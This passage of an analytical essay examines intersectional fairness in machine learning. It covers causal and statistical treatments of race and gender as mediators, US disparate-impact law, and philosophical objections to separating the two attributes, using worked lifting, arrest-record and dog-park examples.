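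Under Kanubala and Valera's printed definition, their own simulated intersectional dataset counts as compounded. They set the coefficients for gender and race to 0 and the coefficient for the interaction to 2. If this changes Black women's approval rate by d and leaves the other three groups' rates unchanged, the average rates for women and men differ by d/2, as do those for Black and white applicants. Bright and colleagues' condition for non-additive intersectionality has a similar flaw. Both can be fixed by measuring the effect of gender among white people and the effect of race among men. In the simulated data, these effects are both zero, as Kanubala and Valera intended.

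Kanubala and Valera generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, one for each condition: no bias, bias on a single attribute, multiple bias, intersectional bias and compounded bias. They then applied existing fairness measures, including subgroup fairness and versions of differential fairness. Scores were lowest for the dataset without bias and increased from single-attribute to intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. They conclude that the measures are more sensitive to additive than to intersectional discrimination.

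That conclusion is doubtful because the datasets contain different amounts of bias. The coefficients are 0.85 and 0.90 in the multiple dataset, where they affect three of the four groups, and 2 in the intersectional dataset, where the interaction affects only one. Other coefficients could have reversed the order. Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. The near-zero scores for the unbiased data therefore show only that those data scored lowest, not that the measures avoid false alarms. For the same reason, the charts cannot establish the further claim that a classifier trained on the data amplified the bias.

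Despite these objections, Kanubala and Valera's results do show that a high score is not enough to identify which kind of bias is present, since every measure rose when they increased the strength of either kind. This follows from the formulas, which compare groups' outcomes without separating the interaction from the single effects. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal decomposition but do not test it. Their simulation would have suited a test of different constraints on each attribute, because it gives gender and race separate effects on education and income.

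### Clinical predictions

In medicine, a prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it. If a model flags a patient as high risk and treatment then prevents the illness, the record shows a false alarm. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, deal with this by comparing error rates under a hypothetical absence of treatment. Let S = 1 if the model predicts high risk, and let Y(0) = 1 if the patient would have the bad outcome without treatment. The counterfactual false negative rate for a group is

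P(S = 0 | Y(0) = 1, group).

The counterfactual here varies the treatment and keeps the patient's race and gender fixed. Wastvedt and colleagues compare these rates across merged groups and summarize the result in a "u-value", which indicates how extreme the differences are compared with those of a hypothetical fair model. They caution that intersectional fairness "must be just one piece of an effort" that also examines the power relationships behind inequity.

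*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) turned this framework into a software toolkit and extended it to predictions that involve no treatment variable. Souligne and Subbian tried the toolkit on a model that predicts whether a patient will have surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. The data cover 3,880 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, and 726 of them had the surgery. The first part of the toolkit compares error rates.

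| | Surgery patients correctly identified | False alarms among other patients |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 45% | 32% |
| White women | 78% | 28% |
| Black men | 72% | 43% |
| Black women | 66% | 39% |

The share of patients the model flagged differed by up to 20 percentage points between merged groups, by 10 between Black and white patients, and by 7 between women and men. Souligne and Subbian take this as evidence that single-attribute audits hide compounding inequities. But a larger gap between merged groups is expected, because each single-attribute rate is an average of the rates for several merged groups.

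The table also does not show disadvantages accumulating for Black women. Among patients who need surgery, the model misses white men most often, and the 33-point gap in correct identification is between white women and white men. For Black women, the joint contrast in correct identification is 66 - 45 = +21 points, in their favour, while the interaction contrast is 66 - 78 - 72 + 45 = -39 points. For false alarms, the joint contrast is 7 points and the interaction contrast is 39 - 28 - 43 + 32 = 0.

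The second test shuffles the merged group labels at random 200 times to check whether the observed differences in estimated error rates are larger than chance would produce. The u-values were close to zero, which is consistent with chance. Souligne and Subbian warn that this does not prove the model is fair, because u-values also approach zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

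Shuffling also holds fixed each patient's 56 other recorded characteristics, such as vital signs and other illnesses. It therefore treats all of them as resolving for both race and gender. If race affects a patient's blood pressure, and blood pressure affects the prediction, the test does not count that route as unfair. An analyst who wanted to count it as unfair for race but not for gender would need a causal model of how race affects each characteristic, which the toolkit does not estimate.

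## When a mediator is acceptable for one attribute but not another

A company that accepts a mediator for gender and rejects it for race needs a reason for the difference. Yang and colleagues argue for this only briefly, with weight-lifting as the example. Two premises would support them:

1. A difference between groups that reaches a decision through a mediator is acceptable only if it did not itself arise from a wrong.
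2. The same mediator can carry differences with different histories.

Men lift more than women on average, largely because of physical differences. A racial gap in a test of strength or skill may instead come from unequal schools or medical care, and a racial gap in arrests from unequal policing. If both explanations are correct, whether a mediator is acceptable depends on the sensitive attribute as well as the mediator.

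The argument also needs a premise that an acceptable difference must be relevant to the decision, because the first premise only identifies unacceptable differences. For example, nobody is at fault for men being taller than women on average, but height is still a bad basis for choosing an accountant.

Data cannot determine whether a mediator is a resolving variable or a proxy variable, which carries an attribute's influence in an unjustifiable way. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) calls both "just descendants" of the attribute and says the user assigns them different characteristics, so whether a mediator is acceptable for a given attribute depends on the user's premises.

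### Testing the premises

As worded, the first premise is too strong. Suppose unequal schooling has left an applicant unable to perform surgery. A hospital can reject him without endorsing the unequal schooling. American law went further in the General Motors case, allowing the company to rely on hiring dates that its own exclusions had shaped. These examples are compatible with a weaker premise, that the wrongful origin of a difference is a reason against relying on it but can be outweighed by other reasons.

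How strong that reason is depends on whether the wrong reduced an ability or distorted the measurement of it. Suppose Black applicants to the moving company score 2 points lower on lifting, one point because of poor medical care and the other because an examiner stops their attempts early. Even an employer who cares only about moving pianos should restore the second point. Restoring the first means giving applicants credit for strength they don't have. That may still be right if the company can train them, but it has a drawback that correcting the examiner's error does not.

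The second premise is more secure, although the causes are rarely as simple as the example suggests. Women may also lift less because they have had less strength training, and employers decide how much strength a test demands. A law review note, *Employers Who Implement Pre-Employment Tests to Screen Their Applicants, Beware (or Not?)*, describes a hypothetical fire department that gives applicants four minutes to carry a 50-pound hose up six flights of stairs and drag the equivalent of a 175-pound person 100 feet, a test few women pass. The weight of the person roughly reflects what firefighters face in real fires, but the department chose the four-minute limit. A single label for whether lifting is an acceptable mediator for gender covers both the physical difference and the department's choice.

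### Job relevance and business necessity

One objection is that a mediator cannot be acceptable for one attribute but not another. A piano weighs the same whoever carries it, so lifting is either relevant to the job for everyone or relevant for no one.

The American business necessity defence gives this view a legal form. It applies to disparate impact, where a rule that does not mention race or sex disadvantages one group. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out three steps in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing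 that the employer refuses an equally effective practice that would do less harm.

The second step has the same wording for every attribute on the list. It is based on Chief Justice Burger's opinion in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), a race case about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that segregated schools had given Black workers an inferior education, but it rejected the requirements because they did not measure ability to do the job. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Waxman, Lee and colleagues applied the statutory test to a sex disparity, in a dispute over a timed run for transit police in Philadelphia. In that dispute, *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Judge Mansmann held that a discriminatory cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications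 for doing the job successfully. Neither case used a separate standard for race or sex.

The third step can come out differently for race and sex. Suppose the moving company tests lifting with a barbell, and Black applicants do worse because fewer of them have used one. A test with boxes would pick equally good movers and close the racial gap, but leave women as far behind as before. A plaintiff could then successfully challenge the barbell test as race discrimination but not as sex discrimination.

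The law explicitly treats age differently from race. Under a separate statute, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older workers by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), the Supreme Court explained that this defence does not require the employer to look for a less harmful alternative. It reasoned that age, unlike race, often affects a person's capacity for a job, and that employers had not intentionally discriminated by age to the same degree. A lifting test could therefore be lawful with respect to age but unlawful with respect to race, which makes it a semi-resolving mediator in practice, for reasons similar to the two premises.

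But the remedy in American law is to change the practice for everyone, whereas Yang and colleagues change individual scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test results based on race or sex. A company that raised a woman's lifting score to what its causal model predicts she would have scored as a man would probably break that law, even if the model were accurate.

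Business necessity can also come in degrees. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proposes measuring how much of a disparity comes from mechanisms outside business necessity and treating that part as discriminatory. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction between weak and strong necessity. Suppose a company knows only applicants' gender, predicts that 55% of men and 45% of women would do a job well, and hires anyone whose predicted chance exceeds 50%. It hires every man and no woman, so the cutoff turns a 10-point gap in predictions into a 100-point gap in decisions. Weak necessity permits only the 10 points that reflect a real difference in performance, while strong necessity also permits the 90 that the cutoff adds. A causal path with no claim to necessity is not allowed to contribute to either gap. Because the definitions apply to each path from an attribute, a company could claim weak necessity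 for gender and none for race.

The strictness of the business necessity defence has become a political question. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) had already criticised the defence as "watered down to include almost anything that furthers a business's goals". The Office of Legal Counsel now says that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. It also requires plaintiffs to show that the practice itself, and not external factors, caused the disparity. Read broadly, this requirement reverses the first premise. Unequal schooling would protect an employer because the gap began in the schools, and Griggs would be hard to explain. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend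 Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

The objection from job relevance holds for abilities, because whether someone can lift a piano matters to the job regardless of how they came to be able or unable to do it. But the objection fails for many records of ability. If a test understates Black applicants' strength, the same score indicates greater strength in a Black applicant than in other applicants, and an employer who treats the score identically for everyone makes worse predictions.

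### Harm that falls under neither rule

A second objection, drawn from Crenshaw, is that separate rules for race and gender resemble the two separate tests that the plaintiffs in DeGraffenreid failed. Crenshaw said Black women can face harms they share with white women, harms they share with Black men, the sum of both, and harms directed at them as Black women. Separate rules can handle the first three but include no rule for the fourth.

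The earlier lifting equation makes the gap visible. Its last term is the point that Black women lost because local gyms turned them away:

X = 10 - 4G - 2R - GR.

Suppose the company decides that the gyms' refusal is the only wrong here. A Black woman lifts 3, so her corrected score should be 4. With white men as the baseline and direct discrimination removed, none of Yang and colleagues' formulas gives her that score. They give her 3 if lifting is resolving for both attributes, 6 if it is resolving only for gender, 8 if only for race, and 10 if for neither.

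A defender of separate constraints can reply that the combination should have a status of its own. Let each s be 1 if the company accepts that part of the difference and 0 if it does not:

corrected X = 10 - 4 × s_G × G - 2 × s_R × R - s_GR × G × R + e.

Accepting the first two parts and rejecting the third gives 4, as required. The reply works in this example, but it requires the analyst to choose a scale and make more judgements. The scale determines the size of the third part. White women lift 60% as much as white men, and Black men 80% as much, so on a multiplicative scale a Black woman with no special disadvantage would lift 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the company would have to correct for 1.8 points instead of 1. With three attributes, each mediator would need seven judgements, one for every attribute and every combination, whereas separate constraints need three.

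A better solution is to add gym access to the graph as a variable between the attributes and lifting. The company can then reject the path through gym access for both attributes and accept the others. A Black woman's corrected score becomes what she would have lifted with access to a gym, which is 4 if lack of access lowered her score by one point, and the choice of scale no longer matters. This keeps the constraints separate and still corrects a harm that affects only Black women. However, it depends on someone knowing about the gyms, and a dataset of lifting scores would not record access to them.

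### Prior arrests

Arrest records are the most disputed mediator. Yang and colleagues reject them because of racial discrimination, but acknowledge the debate. The argument for accepting them is that a judge or employer may reasonably care whether someone has committed crimes before.

The two sides are partly talking about different causal routes from race to prior arrests. Suppose white defendants average 2 prior arrests and Black defendants average 3.5. Heavier policing accounts for 1 of the extra arrests, and the other 0.5 reflects more offending, which is itself caused by poverty and bad schools. For a Black defendant with 3.5 arrests, the court would count all 3.5 if the record is resolving for race, 2 if it is non-resolving, and 2.5 if the court removes only the effect of policing. The 2.5 figure suits a court that wants to predict offending, because it is the record he would have had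 if the police had treated him as they treat white people. The non-resolving figure also removes the consequences of poverty, which relies on a larger moral claim that needs its own defence.

Estimating the 2.5 requires a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police, such as a survey in which people report their own offences, though these surveys also have errors. Checking the record against later arrests would not help, because the same policing produces those arrests.

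The case for accepting the arrest record as a mediator is stronger for gender, but still incomplete. Men may have more arrests mainly because they commit more crimes. But if officers also let women go for conduct that would get a man arrested, the record understates women's offending. If they extend that leniency mostly to white women, the distortion depends on race and gender together, and a correction for race alone would be too large for Black men or too small for Black women.

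Federal policy has moved towards accepting criminal records as a basis for hiring decisions. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) advised employers, in guidance on arrest and conviction records, that an arrest does not establish that someone committed a crime. The EEOC voted to rescind the guidance on 28 October 2026, though employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted in response to it. Now that the Justice Department considers background checks presumptively job-related, the federal government has largely stopped asking employers to consider how a record came about.

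### Who has to prove it

When a mediator's history is unclear, one side has to bear the burden of proof. Yang and colleagues place it on anyone who assumes that the world is already less unfair, or that corrections should be small, "for example by the use of resolving variables". They reason that every approach to intersectional fairness rests on strong assumptions, some of them moral. But an analyst who rejects a mediator also assumes something about its history, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify placing the burden on those who accept it.

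*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, describes two defaults. A skeptic presumes that every influence of a sensitive attribute on a decision is inappropriate, then exempts particular variables as resolving. Someone who takes the benevolent view presumes no unfairness, then marks particular variables as proxies. If people examine every variable, both procedures can reach the same conclusions. The default matters for the variables nobody examines, and a medical or credit dataset may have dozens of these.

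A technical argument supports Yang and colleagues better than the one they give. Treating a mediator as resolving requires the analyst to isolate direct discrimination, and a hidden common cause can ruin that estimate. Suppose unrecorded training U, which averages zero for both men and women, raises both lifting and the qualification score:

X = 10 - 4G + U

Y = X + U - G.

The company marks women down by 1 point. But U equals X - 10 + 4G, so the relationship in the data is

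Y = 2X - 10 + 3G.

A regression would estimate that women get a bonus of 3 points, because a woman who lifts as much as a man has usually trained more, and the regression attributes the benefit of that training to her gender. If the company removed this apparent bonus, the average woman's score would fall from 5 to 2, when it should rise to 6. Treating lifting as non-resolving avoids the error, because that calculation needs only the average scores of women and men. Anyone who calls a mediator resolving therefore makes an extra assumption, and it is fair to ask them to defend it.

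This argument concerns estimation, but a wrong label can also harm people. If a fire department wrongly rejects strength as a basis for hiring, someone may die in a fire. On COMPAS, the non-resolving ranking gave all of the first 500 places to Black defendants, which is hard to defend as a cautious default. The right allocation may depend on the stakes and on which error people can correct later.

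The law has traditionally required the plaintiff to prove the disparity and its cause, the employer to prove necessity, and then the plaintiff to prove that a better alternative exists. In 1989 the Supreme Court made the plaintiff responsible for persuading the court on necessity too, but Congress reversed that in 1991. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* reports a stricter proposal for machine learning by James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Daniel Westreich, an epidemiologist. A court would assume that an employer's model was merely using other factors as a proxy for race unless the employer explained why it was not. This proposal is close to Yang and colleagues' position and nearly the opposite of the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption of job-relatedness.

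Splitting the burden of proof also makes sense for separate constraints. The employer has the performance records and can show whether lifting matters for the job, but it usually knows no more than the applicants about how schools, clinics or the police have treated each group. Whoever bears the burden of proof on that treatment must meet it for each attribute, because evidence that women's lower lifting scores don't result from unfair treatment is not evidence about Black applicants' scores.

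### Structures and communities first

In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) want people to investigate such histories before writing any formal constraint. They object that work on intersectional fairness mostly counts disparities between subgroups and neglects the structures that produce them. They offer ten "desiderata", or minimal requirements, instead of a formula. They want developers to, among other things, question what their categories mean, state their own social position, map who holds power over the decision and its data, and examine privilege as well as disadvantage. They also want affected communities to have the authority to steer, contest or veto the use of data and models.

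Mirsch and colleagues give the example of a German-language test for job placement that rates Black migrant women as having "low integration potential". The test may penalize an accent or a habit of switching between languages. They accept that language competence is a legitimate skill in some settings and a proxy for exclusion in others. Whether a mediator is acceptable therefore depends on the decision being made as well as on the attribute. Fluent German may matter for answering emergency calls but hardly at all for stacking shelves, even when the applicants and their test results are the same.

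Their approach also addresses a practical weakness of causal modelling, which is that a graph an analyst draws alone may omit the route that matters. In the gym example, the company needs to learn that the gyms turned Black women away, and Black women who tried to join are the obvious people to ask. Yang and colleagues would probably agree, since they want "an inclusive vetting process" before anyone deploys an algorithm and calls it fair.

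Mirsch and colleagues add the option of not deploying a system. They hold developers responsible for repairing harms that the system directly causes, and for refusing or redirecting deployment when the harm comes mainly from wider structures that the system can't remedy. Prior arrests seem to fit the second case. But if the system isn't deployed, a judge decides, often using the same arrest record. For this situation, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose comparing the total effect of a sensitive attribute on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's predictions. If being Black raised the chance of detention by 20 percentage points under judges and by 12 under the algorithm, refusing to deploy would leave Black defendants worse off. The comparison can't show that 12 points are acceptable, and because it combines all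 causal routes, it doesn't separate effects through policing from effects through offending.

Mirsch and colleagues' desiderata include no rule for telling when language competence is a skill and when it is a proxy. They also don't explain what should happen if affected communities disagree, as Black men and Black women might about a correction that moves one group above the other. Mirsch and colleagues describe causal approaches as attempts to minimize the direct influence of demographic attributes, which leaves out mediators, so they never consider accepting a mediator for gender and rejecting it for race. Their rule against ranking oppressions doesn't forbid this, because judging where a difference came from doesn't require judging whose oppression matters more. The rule does count against accepting the gender gap merely because the company finds it easier to defend. Like Kong's strong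 sense of fairness, the approach requires more than removing bias, and Mirsch and colleagues concede that it will often be complex and costly. They call for feasibility studies and real cases to find out how organizations could meet the requirements.

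## Whether race and gender can be treated as separate causes

To accept the gender gap in lifting and reject the racial one, the moving company has to work out what a Black woman would have lifted as a white woman. The first version of the equations gives 6, while she actually lifts 4. The 6 is meaningful only if we can make sense of changing her race while she remains a woman. Statisticians, sociologists and philosophers have all doubted that we can, for different reasons.

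### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In 1986 Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could be a treatment in an experiment. A drug can be a cause, but being a woman cannot, because no experimenter can assign it. On this view, "what she would have lifted as a white woman" has no definite value.

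Part of the worry is that it is unclear what changing a person's race would involve. For example, asking what would have happened to Emma DeGraffenreid if she had been white could mean imagining her with different parents and a different childhood, or with the same life until the day she applied to General Motors. These changes could have different results.

Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson responded in 2014 by asking instead how much of a racial gap would remain if Black and white people had the same distribution of socioeconomic circumstances. A policy could at least partly change those circumstances. Jackson's analysis of test scores and wages follows the same strategy.

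Other writers reject the slogan. For Judea Pearl and for philosophers such as James Woodward, a cause is something whose change would change something else, whether or not anyone can bring that change about. The moon's position affects the tides, for example, even though nobody can move the moon. Bright and colleagues rely on this idea in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, where their formulas represent direct interventions on gender and race, and they defend the claim that membership in a demographic category can have effects. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* adds that what race is and whether anyone can manipulate it are less closely connected than many people assume. These replies remove the demand for a practical experiment, but researchers still have to specify what change in race or gender they mean.

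Experiments on discrimination vary race as a decision-maker perceives it. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, describe a 2014 study by the sociologist David Pedulla, who asked people to recommend a starting salary for an assistant manager at a shop. The applicant was either "Brad Miller" or "Darnell Jackson", and had been president of either the Student Advisory Council or the Gay Student Advisory Council. Compared with the straight white man, participants recommended lower salaries for the straight Black man and the gay white man, but about the same salary for the gay Black man. Pedulla could change either race or sexuality while holding the other fixed, and each change had a clear meaning.

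Weinberger points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that such an experiment manipulates a signal through which race influences the outcome, not race itself. Whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. If the name "Darnell Jackson" makes an employer think of a poor family, people can disagree about whether rating the applicant lower for that reason is racial discrimination.

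Changing a signal also affects only some of the arrows in the moving company's graph. Changing the name on a form can change how a recruiter scores an applicant, but not how much the applicant can lift. Experiments with signals therefore make clear what it means to remove direct discrimination by race and by gender separately, but they don't give the 6 a meaning.

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a way to study the earlier arrows by describing race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but researchers can change some of the sticks, or compare people who differ in only one of them. For the moving company, the relevant sticks might be medical care and access to a gym, and the effect of race on lifting would be whatever those sticks contribute. This makes the correction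 more concrete, but some sticks belong to the bundles for both race and gender. If gyms turn away only Black women, the analyst still has to decide whether changing a woman's race should remove the refusal.

Jackson's approach of changing the mediator suggests a reading that doesn't require changing anyone's race. The moving company could give Black women the distribution of lifting scores found among white women, and Black men the distribution found among white men. A Black woman who lifts 7, which is 3 above her group's average, would then get 9, as she does under the semi-resolving formula. On this reading, accepting lifting for gender but not for race means closing the racial gap among women and among men, while leaving the gap between women and men alone. In Jackson's wage data, closing only the racial gap in test scores within each class would shrink the joint gap in log wages from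 -0.29 to about -0.24, if the test-score gap is the same size in both classes.

The objection from manipulation therefore defeats at most the usual interpretation of separate constraints. The company may not be entitled to tell a woman that she would have lifted 9 if she were white, but it can tell her that it is giving her the same credit as a white woman who is equally far above her own group's average. This needs a moral defence, since it is not obvious that an applicant should be judged on her standing within her group. The company also still needs to know how lifting affects the qualification score, but people can change how much they lift.

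The objection does not apply to merged categories and interaction terms when analysts use them only to describe, because comparing the averages of actual groups doesn't require imagining anyone's race being different. It does apply once an analyst calls the coefficient on gender the "effect" of gender. Merging the categories doesn't make the manipulation any easier, because turning a Black woman into a white man changes more about her than changing her race alone.

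### Categories made of their supposed effects

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to what a causal graph assumes about the category itself, and their case does not rest on what experimenters can do. A causal graph is modular, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, which an analyst can change while leaving the others alone. Every calculation of a direct or indirect effect depends on this modularity.

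Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. To isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, Pearl changes sex and holds department choice fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that being a woman, as a social status, consists partly of facts such as who applies to study mathematics and whom people expect to be good at it ("math is a male-y thing"). They argue that if women and men applied to mathematics at the same rate, being a woman would no longer mean what it means now, so the analyst would be measuring the effect of something else.

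They illustrate the idea with religion. Someone might draw causal arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. If those arrows are modular, every Catholic could switch to a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same and have the same effects as before. That is absurd, because the Mass and the belief are part of what makes the religion what it is. Causes come before their effects, as when a rock breaks a window, but the parts of a thing make it up at a single moment, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water. Taking one hydrogen away from water leaves a hydroxide ion, not water with one feature altered.

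Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but this is not like sexism, since earlobes have no wider social significance. If schools steered everyone with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sexism. The direct effect of sex is therefore discriminatory because of the wider pattern of treatment, which a causal graph assigns to the other arrows. Studying the direct effect without those arrows leaves out the reason for caring about it.

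Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to replace causal graphs with "constitutive diagrams" that show which practices and beliefs make up a category. They accept that people would still need a moral theory to decide which uses of the category are wrong. They don't explain how an employer could use such a diagram to rank applicants.

A defender of causal models can reply that changing a fact about one person does not change the society she lives in. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic. Similarly, a Black woman whom a gym admitted would still be a Black woman in a society that treats Black women as ours does. The moving company's counterfactuals concern one applicant at a time, and changing one applicant's lifting score does not change the social meaning of being a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that individual cases matter only for what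 they reveal about categories in general. That may be right for a study of Berkeley's admissions, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether she would have got the job.

The order of events supports this answer. Other people classify a child as Black and as a girl long before she tries to join a gym. The general practice of turning Black women away may be part of what the category means, but a gym's refusal to admit her at 25 is a later event that has causes. The node can stand for how people classify her, while the equations describe how her society treats people classified that way. The model then still includes the social practices, but in its coefficients instead of its nodes.

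This also answers the earlobe example. The wider pattern of treatment can explain why a penalty for women is sexist, even though the arrow representing the penalty doesn't include that pattern. Anyone deciding which mediators are acceptable already has to rely on reasons of this kind from outside the graph.

The critique is much stronger against predictions about large social changes. In the moving company's equations, recruiters mark women down by 1 point. Suppose they do so because they think of lifting as men's work. If a training programme enabled all women to lift as much as men, the equations predict that white women would still be 1 point behind white men. But recruiters who saw women lift as much as men every day might drop the penalty. The gap would then disappear, and the coefficient, though accurate before the programme, would be wrong.

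VanderWeele and Robinson's question has the same weakness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that we learn much about present discrimination by asking what effect race would have if Black families and neighbourhoods had white people's socioeconomic circumstances. Race might mean something quite different in such a world. Intervening on the mediator therefore avoids the first objection but is more exposed to this one, at least when researchers use it to forecast a reform's effects, rather than when a company uses it to adjust the scores of current applicants.

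Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are less convincing when they call it "strange" to ask whom Berkeley would have admitted if mathematics applicants had reported a random sex. A researcher could carry out this signal manipulation, and it would show how admissions officers respond to the sex on a form in the world as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, though, that finding no response would not settle whether the university was treating women fairly.

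Their critique refutes one interpretation of separate constraints, in which race and gender are ingredients with fixed powers and the company removes one of them. It does not refute the narrower interpretation, in which the company compares how differently classified people fare under present practices. It also makes one of the company's judgements harder. If the expectation that women are weak is part of what people mean by womanhood, and it discourages women from training, then a company that accepts gender differences due to lifting also accepts some of what makes gender a disadvantage.

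Merging attributes avoids assuming modularity, since a table of group rates doesn't represent causal relationships. But it is still open to the complaint that fairness research rarely explains what a group is. A merged category treats Black women as people with two particular entries in a dataset, which doesn't explain why this group matters more than people with attached earlobes and green eyes. The same is true of a regression with an interaction term until the analyst adjusts for a variable such as department or household wealth. The adjustment treats that variable as separable from the category, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize such adjustments too.

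### Whether race and gender come apart from each other

Even if gender is distinct from its effects, it might not be distinct from race. Many writers on intersectionality say that race and gender are inseparable, and Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, tries to work out what this could mean.

She first rules out some meanings of the claim that race and gender are inseparable. Nobody can have a gender without having some race, but a person can be a woman without being Black. It is also ordinary for a Black woman to think "if I hadn't been Black" and imagine everything else about herself unchanged. And the two categories don't vanish when combined, the way eggs do in a cake, because Black women would then be neither Black nor women.

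The weaker of the two remaining possibilities is that being Black and being a woman interact but stay separable. Bernstein prefers the stronger one, that being a Black woman explains being Black and being a woman. Explanation usually runs the other way, as when being tall and being curly-haired explain being tall and curly-haired. But studying norms about Black women's hair, for example, teaches us something about the norms for women and the norms for Black people that we would miss if we studied those two sets of norms separately. She compares the combined category to a circle, which seems more basic than the two halves someone might divide it into.

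Bernstein's view is compatible with separate constraints. Take the version of the lifting equation in which gyms turn away Black women. The function for lifting takes gender and race together and gives one average for each combination:

white men 10, white women 6, Black men 8, Black women 3.

We can treat these four numbers as basic and derive everything else from them. Changing race lowers lifting by 3 points for women and by 2 for men, and we can calculate both figures without assuming a separate "effect of race" that is the same for everyone. The semi-resolving formula requires imagining one attribute changed and the other fixed, a step Bernstein herself accepts.

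Her comparison with the circle does suggest a difficulty. If the combination of race and gender is basic, the facts don't determine how to divide Black women's 7-point shortfall in lifting between the two, so the company has to defend the division it uses. This is another form of the problem of choosing a baseline, and the history of the gyms can help settle it.

Bernstein's view supports reporting results for Black women as a group, but she insists that a theory must keep the component categories intact, because many harms are partly explained by one of them. If a causal graph merges them into a product category, the company cannot state a rule about gender alone. Interaction terms keep both attributes but treat the combined category as what remains after the single terms. This reverses her order of explanation without changing any of the numbers.

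Inseparability can also be a claim about social systems rather than categories of people. Dembroff, in *Intersection Is Not Identity, or How to Distinguish Overlapping Systems of Injustice*, contrasts two pictures of how patriarchy and white supremacy intersect. In the first, they are separate systems whose effects combine. Dembroff thinks most social scientists assume this picture, and an earlier draft, *The Metaphysics of Injustice*, gives Bright and colleagues as an example because their graphs represent gender and race as distinct causes. Dembroff defends the second picture, in which the systems overlap, with the same laws, schools and workplaces carrying out both at once.

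The draft illustrates overlap with a morning routine. Making coffee slowly by hand both calms Dembroff down and wakes Dembroff up. The two processes have different aims but consist of the same actions, so neither acts on the other. Dembroff thinks patriarchy and white supremacy overlap in a similar way because ideas about gender contain ideas about race. When the South African runner Caster Semenya became famous, sportswriters questioned whether she was a woman. Dembroff argues that they were judging her muscular body against an ideal of the female body that was also a white ideal.

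If the systems that regulate people by race and by gender interacted, it should be possible in principle to change one without changing the other. Dembroff denies that this is possible because regulating people by gender also regulates them by race. The philosopher Sally Haslanger concludes from such considerations that patriarchy does not exist as a system in its own right. Dembroff disagrees, arguing that overlapping systems differ in the ideals they reproduce, so we can tell them apart just as we can tell a statue from its clay, even though the two are always in the same place.

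Another example from the draft shows why separate constraints can still apply. A man called Daniel hands out treats at a dog park. He likes large dogs and striped dogs, but the two preferences are entangled because only striped dogs look properly large to him. Other dogs of that size remind him of bears. Dembroff describes the chances of a treat in words, which we can replace with invented percentages.

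| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 90% | 60% |
| Other coats | 10% | 40% |

Being large adds 30 points for striped dogs and takes away 30 from the others, so the interaction contrast is 90 - 10 - 60 + 40 = 60 points. If half the dogs are striped, size has no effect on average. Anyone can bring Daniel a small striped dog instead of a large one and see what happens, even if it is impossible to change his idea of size without changing his idea of coats. Dembroff makes the same comparison when asking why large striped dogs get more treats than small striped ones, and answers that Daniel's ideals of size explain the difference.

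Bright and colleagues' variables are like a dog's size and coat, while Dembroff's claims are about something like Daniel's ideals. Dembroff would object that injustice comes from the practice of sorting people by bodily features, not from the features themselves. This is true, but a dog's size still affects whether it gets a treat, even though size matters only because of Daniel's tastes.

The example also shows that "interaction" has two meanings. The interaction contrast is large even though Daniel's ideals overlap and do not act on each other as separate causes. A researcher can therefore add an interaction term to a regression, or merge the attributes, without rejecting Dembroff's view, because both methods describe outcomes without representing the systems behind them.

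Overlap does matter if the company claims to remove racism and leave everything else in place. The corrected lifting score of 6 is what white women lift now. If the ideal of a delicate white woman is partly a racial ideal, a society without racism might also have encouraged white women to train, and their average might have been 7. The company can still say that it treats a Black woman as it would treat a comparable white woman today. Dembroff's argument only rules out the claim that her score is what she would have lifted in a society without racism but with the same sexism, because such a society may be impossible to imagine.

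### Inseparability as a working assumption

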